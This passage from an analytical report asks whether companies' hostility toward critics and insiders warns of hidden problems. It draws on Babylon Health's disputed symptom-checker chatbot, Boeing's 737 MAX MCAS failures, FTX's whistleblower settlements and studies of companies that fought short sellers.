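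David Watkins, a consultant oncologist at the Royal Marsden hospital in London, began raising concerns about it in 2017, posting anonymously on Twitter as @DrMurphy11. He invented patients, entered their symptoms, and published videos of the advice it gave. Some of the symptoms were common complaints such as colds, and others were "red flags" that doctors treat as possible emergencies.

In his best-known example, he described to the chatbot a 67-year-old smoker with pain in the centre of the chest. It suggested gastritis (inflammation of the stomach) or a sickle cell crisis (a complication of an inherited blood disorder) and advised seeing a GP within six hours. The cardiologist Amitava Banerjee confirmed on the BBC's Newsnight in February 2020 that a heart attack was far more likely, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11*.

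A test that Watkins published in September 2019 was more revealing because he changed only the patient's sex. He told the chatbot about a 59-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea, once as a man and once as a woman. For the man, it raised possible heart problems and recommended going to an emergency department or calling an ambulance. For the woman, it suggested depression or a panic attack. Because the software had recognised a possible heart attack in the man, its failure to do so in the woman pointed to a fault that would probably affect many women with the same symptoms, rather than a one-off error.

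Other researchers were sceptical too. Hamish Fraser and David Wong, who work in health informatics, helped Wired UK compare symptom checkers in 2017, and Babylon's was the worst at identifying common illnesses such as asthma and shingles. In June 2018 Babylon claimed that its AI could diagnose common diseases as well as human doctors could. Coiera (2018) noted in *Paper Review* that the company's evaluation had used artificial patients. Later that year, Coiera, Fraser and Wong wrote in the Lancet that they had found no convincing evidence that the chatbot outperformed doctors in any realistic situation, and warned that it might do significantly worse.

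In Pulse's *Babylon launches ‘troll’ attack on doctor who tested AI app*, Watkins said he thought the flaws had become "critical" by May 2018. He asked for a meeting with Babylon and the regulators, but said nobody acknowledged the request. In February 2019 he wrote again to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. It replied in August, but he saw too little change.

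### The fight with the Care Quality Commission

Babylon had already clashed with another regulator by then. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health services in England, inspected Babylon's video GP service in July 2017, so its findings reveal little about the chatbot. Inspectors worried that people could misuse prescriptions and that Babylon did not always pass information to a patient's own GP. In *Babylon CQC report published after injunction lifted*, the trade journal HSJ reported that the CQC had found the service unsafe in some areas.

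Babylon went to the High Court to stop the CQC from publishing its report. On 8 December 2017 the court ruled that the CQC could publish, and the report came out that day with minor amendments. Babylon dropped its challenge and paid £11,000 towards the regulator's legal costs. *Babylon threatened to sue CQC, emails reveal* (Digital Health News, 2018) describes emails showing that the company had also privately threatened to sue for any commercial damage. It had suggested, too, that the chief inspector of primary care might appear biased because he had links to two possible competitors.

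Babylon said that the report contained factual errors and that the inspectors did not understand digital services. Its medical director said the company had a "duty" to point out such shortcomings, according to Digital Health News' *Babylon Health Services says it has ‘duty’ to point out CQC ‘shortcomings’* (2017). A sound company might also challenge a report it thought was wrong, and a court is a fair place to do so because the regulator can respond there. The threat of damages is harder to defend, because it could also discourage inspectors from publishing accurate findings. The lawsuit came too late to be an early warning about the video service, because the inspectors had already found the problems that Babylon did not want published.

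### The "troll" press release

On 24 February 2020 Watkins gave his name in public for the first time, at a Royal Society of Medicine conference in London. In his talk, he asked for independent checks on companies like Babylon. That night Babylon issued a press release calling him a "troll" who had targeted its staff, partners and regulators and had tweeted "defamatory content".

Babylon had gone through its records of how Watkins had used the app. It wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours on 2,400 tests and raised fewer than 100 results that concerned him. It said that a panel of senior clinicians, whom it did not name, had reviewed these and found 20 "genuine errors". Babylon also accused him of 6,000 "misleading attacks", without saying what they were. Watkins told TechCrunch that he had not even sent 6,000 tweets in total (*AI chatbot maker Babylon Health attacks clinician in PR stunt*,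 2020).

Babylon's press release combined a smear with part of a reasoned denial. The error count could have been useful evidence if Babylon had published the cases and the panel's reasoning, but it published neither. MedCity News reported that the company did not confirm which errors it had corrected.

Watkins called the release "mildly threatening" and worried that it would discourage Babylon's own staff from speaking up, though nobody showed that any employee had kept quiet. He also could no longer open his test history, which he had been using to check whether Babylon had fixed old faults. He did not know why. If Babylon had shut him out deliberately, that would count as withdrawal of access, but a software fault could also have been the cause.

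### Why 20 errors in 2,400 tests do not answer the complaint

Twenty errors in 2,400 tests is a rate of 0.8%, but that rate depends partly on what counts as a test. Watkins estimated that he had completed only 800 to 900 full consultations, and he suspected that Babylon had included attempts that froze or broke off. If he completed 850, the error rate would be 2.4%, and 100 concerning results would be about 12% of the tests. Watkins said that he found a problem in one of every two or three tests.

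None of these percentages measures how often the chatbot gave patients bad advice, because Watkins chose his cases rather than testing a random sample of patients. He also often repeated an old case to see whether Babylon had corrected it, and repeating a corrected case makes the product look safer. If a tester finds an error, waits for the company to fix it and then runs the case nine more times without a problem, the record changes from one error in one test to one error in ten.

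An overall error rate also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a million people use a symptom checker and 1% of them, or 10,000, have signs of a heart attack. If the symptom checker wrongly reassures one in five of those people and advises everyone else correctly, 2,000 people with possible heart attacks get dangerous advice. The overall error rate is only 0.2%, a quarter of the rate that Babylon presented as reassuring.

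Watkins complained that Babylon's chatbot gave dangerous advice for particular symptoms. Babylon could have answered by showing that the advice was medically correct or that it had corrected the fault. It could also have asked independent doctors to compile a set of emergencies, then published how many of them the chatbot sent for urgent help. The test would also need non-emergencies, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency. Babylon conceded 20 genuine errors, which confirmed that at least some of the complaint was true.

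Babylon also argued that people had used its AI millions of times and "not one single patient" had reported harm. This shows only that the company had received no reports. TechCrunch pointed out that a patient who dies cannot complain. A patient who falls seriously ill after taking bad advice may also blame the illness rather than the app.

### Babylon's side

Babylon said it had tried at every stage to start "a positive conversation", and that Watkins had refused its invitation to test the AI and meet the senior doctors who built it. This conflicts with his account that his request in 2018 went unanswered. Both accounts could be true if the company approached the anonymous Twitter account at one time and overlooked his request at another, but neither side published the messages that would settle the question. The two sides finally met at the conference. Watkins said he felt his conversations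 with Babylon's leaders there were constructive, and that he had expected a more mature response afterwards.

In the press release, Babylon also invited Watkins to publish all of his tests and let an independent expert assess them. Digital Health News' *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (2020) reported that some doctors found this ironic, because Babylon had not published a randomised trial of the chatbot in a peer-reviewed journal. An independent analysis of Watkins's tests might have settled which answers were wrong, but it could not have shown how the chatbot performed with ordinary patients. Babylon had told Undark in 2019 that it was planning trials that would measure this.

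On privacy, a Babylon spokesperson told Lovett that the data came from hypothetical cases and were "non-personal statistical data" (*Chatbot Babylon fires back at Twitter critic*). The company said it did not publish real patients' health data. Watkins had invented his symptoms, so they revealed nothing about his own health. But to discredit him, Babylon had linked the figures to his Twitter name on the day he identified himself.

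Babylon also cited official approval. It said that the National Health Service had validated its technology as safe ten times, that it met standards in five countries, and that the CQC had recently rated its leadership "Outstanding". A company that believed all of this could sincerely think an anonymous critic was being unfair, and some sound companies would lose their temper after three years of critical tweets. The release is therefore weaker evidence of a concealed danger than the Theranos threats. Babylon's treatment of Watkins was also inconsistent. When he published the chest-pain test on a man and a woman in September 2019, the company had replied in a conciliatory tone while defending the chatbot's performance. Anyone who judged Babylon by that reply would have seen no hostility, although Watkins was already reporting a serious fault.

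### The medicines regulator's letter

Watkins met MHRA officials in October 2020. On 4 December two of them, Duncan McPherson (clinical director for devices) and Johan Ordish (head of software), wrote to him that his "concerns are all valid and ones that we share". HSJ's *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’* (2021) made the letter public on 4 March 2021. Two days later The Independent, which had also seen a copy, quoted more of it in Lintern's *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (2021).

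The letter strongly supports Watkins, but it is not a formal finding against Babylon. The officials wrote that he had raised "a complex set of issues", some of which fell outside the agency's powers, and that confidentiality prevented them from discussing any particular investigation. They did not say which of his tests had persuaded them. Babylon replied that the MHRA had made no public statement about its product's safety or compliance and had imposed no penalty.

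Outsiders could not get the missing information. The MHRA refused a request for doctors' correspondence about Babylon, explaining that the law forbade it to release information about named manufacturers or investigations of adverse incidents (*Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence (FOI 21/248)*, 2021).

The evidence shows that the chatbot gave some dangerous advice to invented patients, that Babylon acknowledged 20 errors and that the regulator shared Watkins's concerns. Neither Watkins's published tests nor the reports of the MHRA letter identify a real patient whom the chatbot injured. The evidence against Theranos is stronger, because the company voided tens of thousands of real patients' results. But the MHRA kept its incident records confidential, so the lack of a named victim is only weak evidence that the chatbot injured no one.

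Babylon collapsed in 2023 because it ran out of money, not because a regulator had banned the chatbot. The company had expanded rapidly abroad, and by 2022 the United States was its main target, according to NHS For Sale's *Babylon Health*. The MHRA letter, which came more than two years before the collapse, is much better evidence than this financial failure that Watkins was right about medical safety.

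### How much warning the hostility gave

The table compares the dates of the hostile acts with when solid evidence first became public and when regulators confirmed it. For Theranos, the evidence was the Journal article of October 2015, and the confirmation was the CMS finding of January 2016. For Babylon, the evidence was the tests that Watkins and Wired UK made public in 2017, and the confirmation was the MHRA letter of December 2020.

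| Hostile act | Date | Who could see it | Public evidence | Regulator's confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balwani's reply to Shultz | April 2014 | Shultz and the people he told | 18 months later | 21 months later |
| Threats to the Journal's suspected sources | From about May 2015 | The recipients and those they confided in | About 5 months later | About 8 months later |
| Babylon's press release about Watkins | February 2020 | Anyone | Over 2 years earlier | 9 months later |

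Theranos's hostility to critics came early, but almost nobody outside the company could use it as a warning. It gave patients and ordinary investors no advance notice, because the Journal did not publish Shultz's account of the lawyers and investigators until November 2016, ten months after the CMS finding.

George Shultz was one of the few people who could have acted on it, because he was a director and his grandson Tyler told him about the failings in person. A board that interviewed departing laboratory staff might have heard the same from Cheung and Rosendorff. An earlier inspection would have helped patients, since Theranos went on using the Edison for about 15 months after Tyler Shultz's email. The patient with the false HIV result paid for her test in May 2015, the same month Balwani named the three suspected sources.

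Walgreens had a better early sign than hostility. Theranos had promised that fewer than 10% of customers would need blood drawn from a vein, but Walgreens kept count, and the figure never fell below 40%. In August 2014, 14 months before the Journal's article, Walgreens cut the number of stores it planned to equip by the end of 2015 from 500 to 200. The count showed that the fingertip technology was falling far short of Theranos's promise, though it did not prove that any test result was wrong.

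Babylon's hostility was public but came late. By February 2020 anyone could watch Watkins's videos or read the Lancet paper, both of which were more informative than an insult. The 2017 court case came three years before the MHRA letter, but it concerned the video service. It could warn about the chatbot only if a company that fights one regulator is likely to have faults in its other products too. The press release might still have prompted a regulator to act sooner, since Babylon used it to admit to 20 errors. But Watkins had been reporting such errors to the MHRA for at least a year by then, so the regulator did not need Babylon's hostility to learn about them.

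## Cooperative in public, harsh to insiders: Boeing and FTX

Boeing and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX showed outsiders little hostility before they failed. Boeing worked closely with its regulator, and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, told Congress that he welcomed oversight of his industry. Employees at both companies had raised serious concerns that the public heard about only later. Anyone judging the companies by their public quarrels would have missed the danger, but their treatment of their own staff might have been a better guide.

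### How MCAS brought down two aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 as the latest version of an airliner from the 1960s. Its engines were larger than the previous model's and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When MCAS calculated that the nose was too high, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

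The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down during normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention the switches in the log. The next day the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

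The fullest account of what Boeing knew before the 737 MAX crashes is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of it rests on emails and test records that Boeing employees wrote before the crashes, so hindsight cannot have influenced that evidence.

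### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design in the United States, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives judged on the FAA's behalf whether a design met its rules, while Boeing paid and supervised them. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate work, because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. The drawback is that the regulator gets its information from people whose careers depend on the company.

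In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). An international review in 2019 counted 24 FAA engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing's roughly 1,500 representatives. The review also found that Boeing's internal procedures made it harder for the representatives to contact the FAA directly. Such procedures can keep a regulator uninformed even if nobody threatens anyone.

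### What Boeing withheld from the FAA

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a flight simulator, and he described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots react within four seconds. Boeing engineers repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing said no rule required it to share those documents.

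Boeing employees also chose their words to avoid scrutiny. At a meeting in June 2013, they planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the removal.

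Boeing had a large financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. In 2011 it had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million on this contract alone. In the model of why companies attack critics, this is part of L, the loss a company suffers if the criticism succeeds, and Boeing would have suffered it before anyone was hurt.

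Some of Boeing's private language about regulators was belligerent. In March 2017 its chief technical pilot for the 737 told colleagues that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator training. He also talked at least one foreign airline out of using a simulator. Boeing's public statements about simulator training were bland. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided the matter, Boeing announced in a press release that pilots of the older model would not need a simulator course.

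Boeing also kept quiet about a broken alert that was supposed to warn MAX pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. The FAA did not consider the alert essential to safety, so Boeing may have seen the delay as harmless.

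In May 2017, Boeing stopped all MAX test flights "out of an abundance of caution" after the maker of the plane's engines reported that some parts might be defective. Boeing also returned about 30 engines for inspection. Its caution about the engines was probably genuine, but it did not indicate how Boeing was handling MCAS.

It is also unclear how many of Boeing's leaders knew there was anything to hide. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign. He told the committee that he had not known at the time that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken so long to respond. If that is true, he had never received the warnings and so was not hiding them.

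### The engineers and managers who objected

Several employees had identified the fault before the MAX carried a passenger. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". After a test flight in June 2016, a representative again raised the danger of faulty sensor readings and doubted whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating. Colleagues, especially the test pilots, discounted these concerns. When another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", but added that a pilot who fought the system could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. The representative did not take the matter to the FAA.

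Other engineers wanted to add synthetic airspeed, a system that estimates an aircraft's speed from satellite positioning and other data and can also help reveal a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing had already installed it on the 787, and an internal paper of March 2014 recommended it for the 737. According to an employee's internal complaint, managers rejected the idea three times because of its cost and its effect on pilot training. An engineer told a Senate committee in 2020 that his manager had argued against the system in 2015 by saying, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, said he had never heard of the proposal until newspapers reported it.

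The internal complaint also said that "the fear of retaliation is high". Newspapers published the complaint in October 2019, and it refers to criticism after fatal accidents, so it is weaker evidence of what employees feared before the crashes.

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the 737 MAX. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme. Thirty-eight unfinished aircraft stood outside the factory, and Pierson wrote that exhausted employees under pressure to meet the schedule were bypassing established procedures. He recommended stopping the production line temporarily and said he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft.

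Campbell answered politely the next morning that quality came before the schedule and that Pierson was right about tired workers. But Pierson got a meeting only after five weeks and another email. At the meeting, he told Campbell that the armed forces would stop work in such conditions. By Pierson's account, Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing went on increasing production, and Pierson retired early in August.

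After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. A company lawyer discussed Pierson's concerns with him in January 2019. On 19 February Pierson wrote to every member of the board, and nobody replied. The second crash came 19 days later. Pierson then wrote to the FAA, which took five months to arrange an interview. Muilenburg later told Congress that Boeing had looked into the concerns and added quality checks.

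Pierson's case shows how Boeing handled a serious warning from a senior employee. However, he knew nothing about MCAS, the flawed system behind both fatal crashes, and the House committee found no evidence that the production problems he described had contributed to either crash.

The committee did not report that Boeing dismissed, sued or threatened the person who objected in any of these episodes. Colleagues overruled the engineers, Campbell met Pierson but did not stop the production line, and the board never replied to Pierson. None of this counts as hostile on the scale of responses used here. It resembles Westrum's bureaucratic organisation, which neglects people who bring bad news, more than his pathological one, which punishes them. Someone looking only for hostile acts would have found no warning sign at Boeing, even with full access to these emails.

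### The survey on undue pressure

The best evidence that employees were afraid comes from Boeing's own survey in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX. More than 520 people in Boeing's certification unit took part. Of the authorized representatives who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and four out of five of those had encountered it more than once. The causes they named included heavy workloads, the schedule and their dual role. The survey also found that 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported undue pressure.

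It is hard to say whether 39% is unusually high, because there is no comparable figure for another aircraft manufacturer. According to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*, the survey also covered several of Boeing's airliners, so it does not show that pressure was worse on the MAX. In a February 2020 draft survey of the FAA's own safety employees, 34% said that fear of retribution was one reason people did not report safety issues. The questions were different, so the two percentages cannot be compared directly. But the FAA figure suggests that fear of speaking up is common, which would make it a weak sign of hidden safety problems.

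Boeing and the FAA were reassured by other figures. Muilenburg told Congress that 97% of the employees in the survey understood the process for reporting undue pressure. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 80% were confident that procedures existed to deal with it, and that the FAA had interviewed dozens of representatives and found the process "well understood". But employees can understand a process and still expect to suffer for using it. The interviewers would have learned more by asking what had happened to the last person who complained.

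Congress obtained the survey only because an individual handed it over. Boeing had not included it in the documents it formally supplied, according to Bloomberg. The survey was public by October 2019, a year after the first crash and nearly three years after Boeing had the results.

### Boeing after the crashes

The FAA later proposed to fine Boeing $1.25 million for putting undue pressure on employees who did safety work on the agency's behalf. Focus Malaysia's *FAA employees survey* adds that Boeing had created a new organisation to investigate complaints of such pressure.

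Congress also ordered an independent panel to examine safety culture at Boeing and other manufacturers. The panel reported to the FAA in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. By then, Boeing had changed the management of its certification unit to protect employees from interference. The panel considered this an improvement but found that managers still had opportunities to retaliate, particularly through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first.

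In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. It suspended the case under an agreement in which Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors separately charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms in December. In May 2025 the two sides agreed on a deal that spared Boeing a conviction in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025 over the objections of victims' families, so no trial has tested how much Boeing's senior leaders knew.

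### Bankman-Fried's charm

FTX was an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies and left their money on deposit. Bankman-Fried also owned a hedge fund, Alameda Research, and secretly let it use billions of dollars of customers' money. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in November 2022, FTX could not pay them and went bankrupt. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

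Until then he had been unusually agreeable to people who might have investigated him. He testified before House and Senate committees, and in 2022 he supported a Senate bill that would have put crypto exchanges under a federal regulator. He was among the largest donors in that year's elections, giving about $40 million in disclosed contributions, mostly to Democrats. He gave long, friendly interviews and funded journalism through a family foundation. Alameda also secretly lent millions of dollars to the chief executive of a crypto news site. After the collapse, a Vox reporter asked him whether his support for regulation had been just PR, and he said yes.

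FTX also gave to charity on a large scale. The bankruptcy examiner received a list of more than 1,200 donations, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some of this generosity may have been sincere. Honest companies also give to charity and lobby politicians, so neither habit distinguished FTX from them.

Bankman-Fried did publicly accuse a rival in the week before FTX's bankruptcy. On 7 November 2022 he wrote on Twitter that a competitor was attacking FTX with "false rumors" and that the company was "fine". A news site had published details of Alameda's weak balance sheet five days earlier, and FTX filed for bankruptcy four days after the post. A customer who waited for public hostility as a warning sign would have had very little time to act.

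### Seven complaints and $25 million

Some FTX insiders had a much worse experience. The bankruptcy court appointed a former prosecutor, Robert Cleary, to review the many investigations into the company. In *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (May 2024), he found that FTX had settled with seven whistleblowers for more than $25 million in total, an average of about $3.6 million each. News reports gave the number of whistleblowers as six or seven, but CryptoNewz's *FTX Group Paid $25 Million In Settlement To Whistleblowers Before Collapse* quotes Cleary as saying seven.

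The seven whistleblowers' allegations included market manipulation, insider trading and breaches of money-laundering rules, according to DL News' *FTX paid $25m to whistleblowers before bankruptcy*. Some alleged that FTX had mixed customers' money with its own, which was closely related to the main fraud. The examiner reported these claims as allegations, and a settlement does not prove that all of them were true.

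One whistleblower was an executive at FTX.US, the company's American business. The executive wrote to Bankman-Fried and two colleagues that the group had misled regulators and investors and lacked a proper corporate structure. CryptoPotato reports that one recipient, Dan Friedberg, a senior lawyer at the company, said the executive should not have put these claims in writing. His reply would make sense if he was worried about who might read the letter later.

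In April 2023, John Ray, the insolvency specialist who took charge of FTX after its collapse, had already described two other incidents. A lawyer learned that Alameda was sending money to FTX's customers from one of its own bank accounts, and raised concerns about Alameda's controls and leadership. FTX dismissed the lawyer less than three months after hiring them. Brett Harrison, the president of FTX.US, complained to Bankman-Fried about how he managed the company. By Ray's account, FTX then cut Harrison's bonus drastically, and an in-house lawyer told him to apologise, but he refused. Both are clear cases of retaliation, and the dismissed lawyer's concerns were about conduct closely connected with the fraud.

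Payments to people who leave are harder to interpret. After the examiner's report, Harrison denied receiving $16 million or signing a settlement. He said he had kept part of his shares and that his exit agreement contained standard confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, according to CryptoPotato's *FTX Paid $25M to Whistleblowers Before Collapse, Reveals Examiner’s Report*. Many sound companies use such terms, so they are weak evidence of fraud. Seven settlements with people who had all alleged wrongdoing are much stronger evidence, but only someone who could see them together would have noticed the pattern.

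FTX kept no record of employees' complaints, and the examiner's team found these by going through severance packages. An inspector who asked for the number of complaints would have got the reassuring answer that there were none. The Block's *FTX Group paid $25 million to settle whistleblowers' claims* (2024) reports that the company did not have a complete list of its employees when it went bankrupt. Nobody can therefore say what proportion of the staff objected.

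### What the auditors saw

FTX could show investors clean audits for 2021, the year before it collapsed. The accounting firm Prager Metis had approved the international exchange's accounts, and Armanino had approved the American exchange's. But the exchanges' most important debtor, Alameda, was a separate company under the same owner. It prepared its own accounts, and Ray found no sign that anyone had audited them.

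The US Securities and Exchange Commission later accused Prager Metis of failing to understand the risk posed by FTX's relationship with Alameda, and of taking on the audit without properly assessing whether it had the necessary skills. The firm settled in 2024 without admitting the charges. If the accusation is right, FTX had little reason to bully its auditors, because they weren't asking the questions that would have exposed it. An observer who took good relations with the auditors as a sign that FTX was sound would have been misled.

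Outside lawyers were no more reliable as critics. ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management* describes the examiner's finding about a firm that had advised FTX. His report largely cleared another firm, Sullivan & Cromwell. A company pays its lawyers to help it, so their willingness to keep working for it is weak evidence about whether it has a hidden problem.

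### What a financial failure can show about safety

The hidden danger at FTX, unlike at Boeing, was to customers' deposits rather than to lives. The case therefore can't show that companies which silence employees tend to make dangerous products, and it can't be counted as a third example of a safety failure alongside Boeing and Theranos.

The FTX case is more useful as evidence of how information gets lost. Whether the problem is missing money or a bad sensor, an employee has to notice it, report it and find someone willing to act. FTX interrupted this process with money as well as threats, while its founder was campaigning for regulation.

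The two companies also differed in what their leaders knew. Bankman-Fried knew about the missing money and had a direct motive to silence anyone who found out. At Boeing, information about the aircraft's fault was scattered among engineers, test pilots and representatives, and at least one senior manager said he had never received it. Retaliation may therefore be a better sign of deliberate concealment than of a danger that managers have failed to understand. This is a serious limitation for safety, because a fault is as dangerous when an aircraft's makers misunderstand it as when they hide it.

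### Who could have known, and when

| | Boeing | FTX |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden problem | One faulty sensor could make software push the nose down | Alameda was using customers' deposits |
| Public manner | Close cooperation with the FAA | Support for regulation, political donations, friendly interviews |
| Treatment of insiders | Mostly overruled or ignored, while many feared consequences | Settlements with seven, at least one dismissal |
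| People who could have acted earlier | Managers, the board, and the FAA if it had asked | In-house lawyers, and investors if they had interviewed people who left |
| When the public learned how insiders had fared | From October 2019, a year after the first crash | April 2023 and May 2024, 5 and 18 months after the bankruptcy |

The FAA had the best opportunity because it had the authority to interview the representatives, and it did interview dozens of them. The 2016 survey existed for almost two years before the Lion Air crash. If the agency had read it and asked the worried representatives for examples, it might have heard about the sensor, although several representatives who knew of problems with MCAS had chosen not to report them. FTX's investors were in a weaker position because they could not demand documents, but they could have refused to invest until they had spoken privately with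 former executives.

The public had some warning about Boeing from a regulator and the press. In December 2015, the FAA announced that Boeing would pay $12 million to settle a series of enforcement cases, many involving slow or inadequate correction of known problems. In September 2018, seven weeks before the first crash, the Seattle Times reported that the Renton factory was thousands of jobs behind schedule. Neither concerned MCAS, but both were better reasons to look harder at Boeing than its tone.

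### Is the treatment of insiders more telling than public tone?

These two cases support that conclusion, but only weakly. At both companies, public conduct gave almost no warning, while some employees knew about the problem or something close to it. Theranos also fits, because its managers belittled and later threatened laboratory staff while the company was still winning public praise. But all three are famous failures, and estimating a likelihood ratio would also require cases without hidden problems.

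The evidence about insiders is also more distorted than the evidence about public tone. Anyone can read a successful company's press releases, but outsiders see its severance agreements only if someone leaks them or a court opens the files. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of companies with a hidden problem mistreat employees who raise concerns, and that 40% of sound companies do too. The true likelihood ratio is 1.5, so mistreatment is a weak signal. Suppose also that every company with a problem collapses and every sound one survives, and that investigators uncover 90% of the mistreatment at the failed companies, while only 10% becomes public at the survivors. Mistreatment will then be publicly known at 54% of the failed companies and 4% of the survivors, which gives an apparent ratio of 13.5, nine times the true figure.

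A fair test needs information collected before any failure, from companies that later did well and companies that did not. Boeing provides one small example. Between May and July 2021 the FAA surveyed Boeing's certification staff, and 35% of those it interviewed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. The agency wrote that Boeing's culture "appears to hamper" the staff from communicating openly with it, as Aviación al Día's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021) reported that August. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX shortly after takeoff because workers at Renton had not put back four bolts.

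The public warning came more than two years before the accident. But the survey covered people who certify designs, while the accident was caused by a mistake in the factory, and two crashes had already given everyone a reason to suspect Boeing. Boeing surveyed about 2,100 workers four months after the panel blew off. According to Gulf News, fewer than half of the frontline manufacturing staff said that schedule pressure had not caused their team to lower its standards. That result is more closely related to the cause of the accident, but it came too late to predict it.

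What an employee has noticed is usually more informative than how the company treats them. The representative who asked about a single sensor in a 2015 email had identified the weakness that later contributed to both crashes. A regulator who read that email could have tested the sensor without knowing how the company had treated its author. Bad treatment matters most because it discourages people from writing such emails and may lead a company, as at FTX, to keep no record of them.

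## What happens after companies fight short sellers

Stock market records include many companies that did not fail, unlike the histories of Theranos, Babylon, Boeing and FTX. Short sellers publish accusations against dozens of listed companies a year. Some companies fight back and others ignore the accusations, and public records show what happened to both groups.

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. An activist short seller also publishes its reasons for expecting the price to fall, and profits if other investors believe them. A company can hurt a short seller by suing or by persuading its shareholders to stop lending their shares, which they can recall at any time.

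### Share returns after a fight

Lamont's sample covers 327 incidents between 1977 and 2002 in which 266 companies fought short sellers. The incidents comprise 175 belligerent statements, 101 lawsuits or official investigations of short sellers (most of them at the company's request), and 51 technical moves to make the shares hard to borrow. In one such move, a company required shareholders to send in their paper certificates to receive a dividend, which took those shares out of brokers' hands.

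In the year after they fought short sellers, the companies' shares trailed the market by an average of 2.34% a month, or about 25% in total. The shortfall reached 42% after three years. Comparing each company with others of similar size, valuation and recent performance reduced the first-year gap only to 1.88% a month. But results varied widely, and the shares matched or beat the market in 41% of the monthly observations.

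When companies only made belligerent statements, their returns then fell short by 2.28% a month, almost the same as the 2.24% shortfall after legal action. If companies with more to hide responded more harshly, returns should have been worse after legal action than after statements alone. But Lamont suspects that some companies that seemed only to talk also took action that the press missed, which would make the difference look smaller.

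One of his cases, Solv-Ex, fits the popular view that companies fight because they are guilty. Solv-Ex claimed it could extract oil cheaply from tar-laden sand, and short sellers called the company a fraud. In February 1996 Solv-Ex urged shareholders to take delivery of their certificates, and its shares rose from about $25 to $35 in under three weeks. Later it hired private investigators and sued a well-known short seller. By July 1997 the shares were worth $4.25, and the company went bankrupt that year. A court ruled in 2000 that Solv-Ex had defrauded investors.

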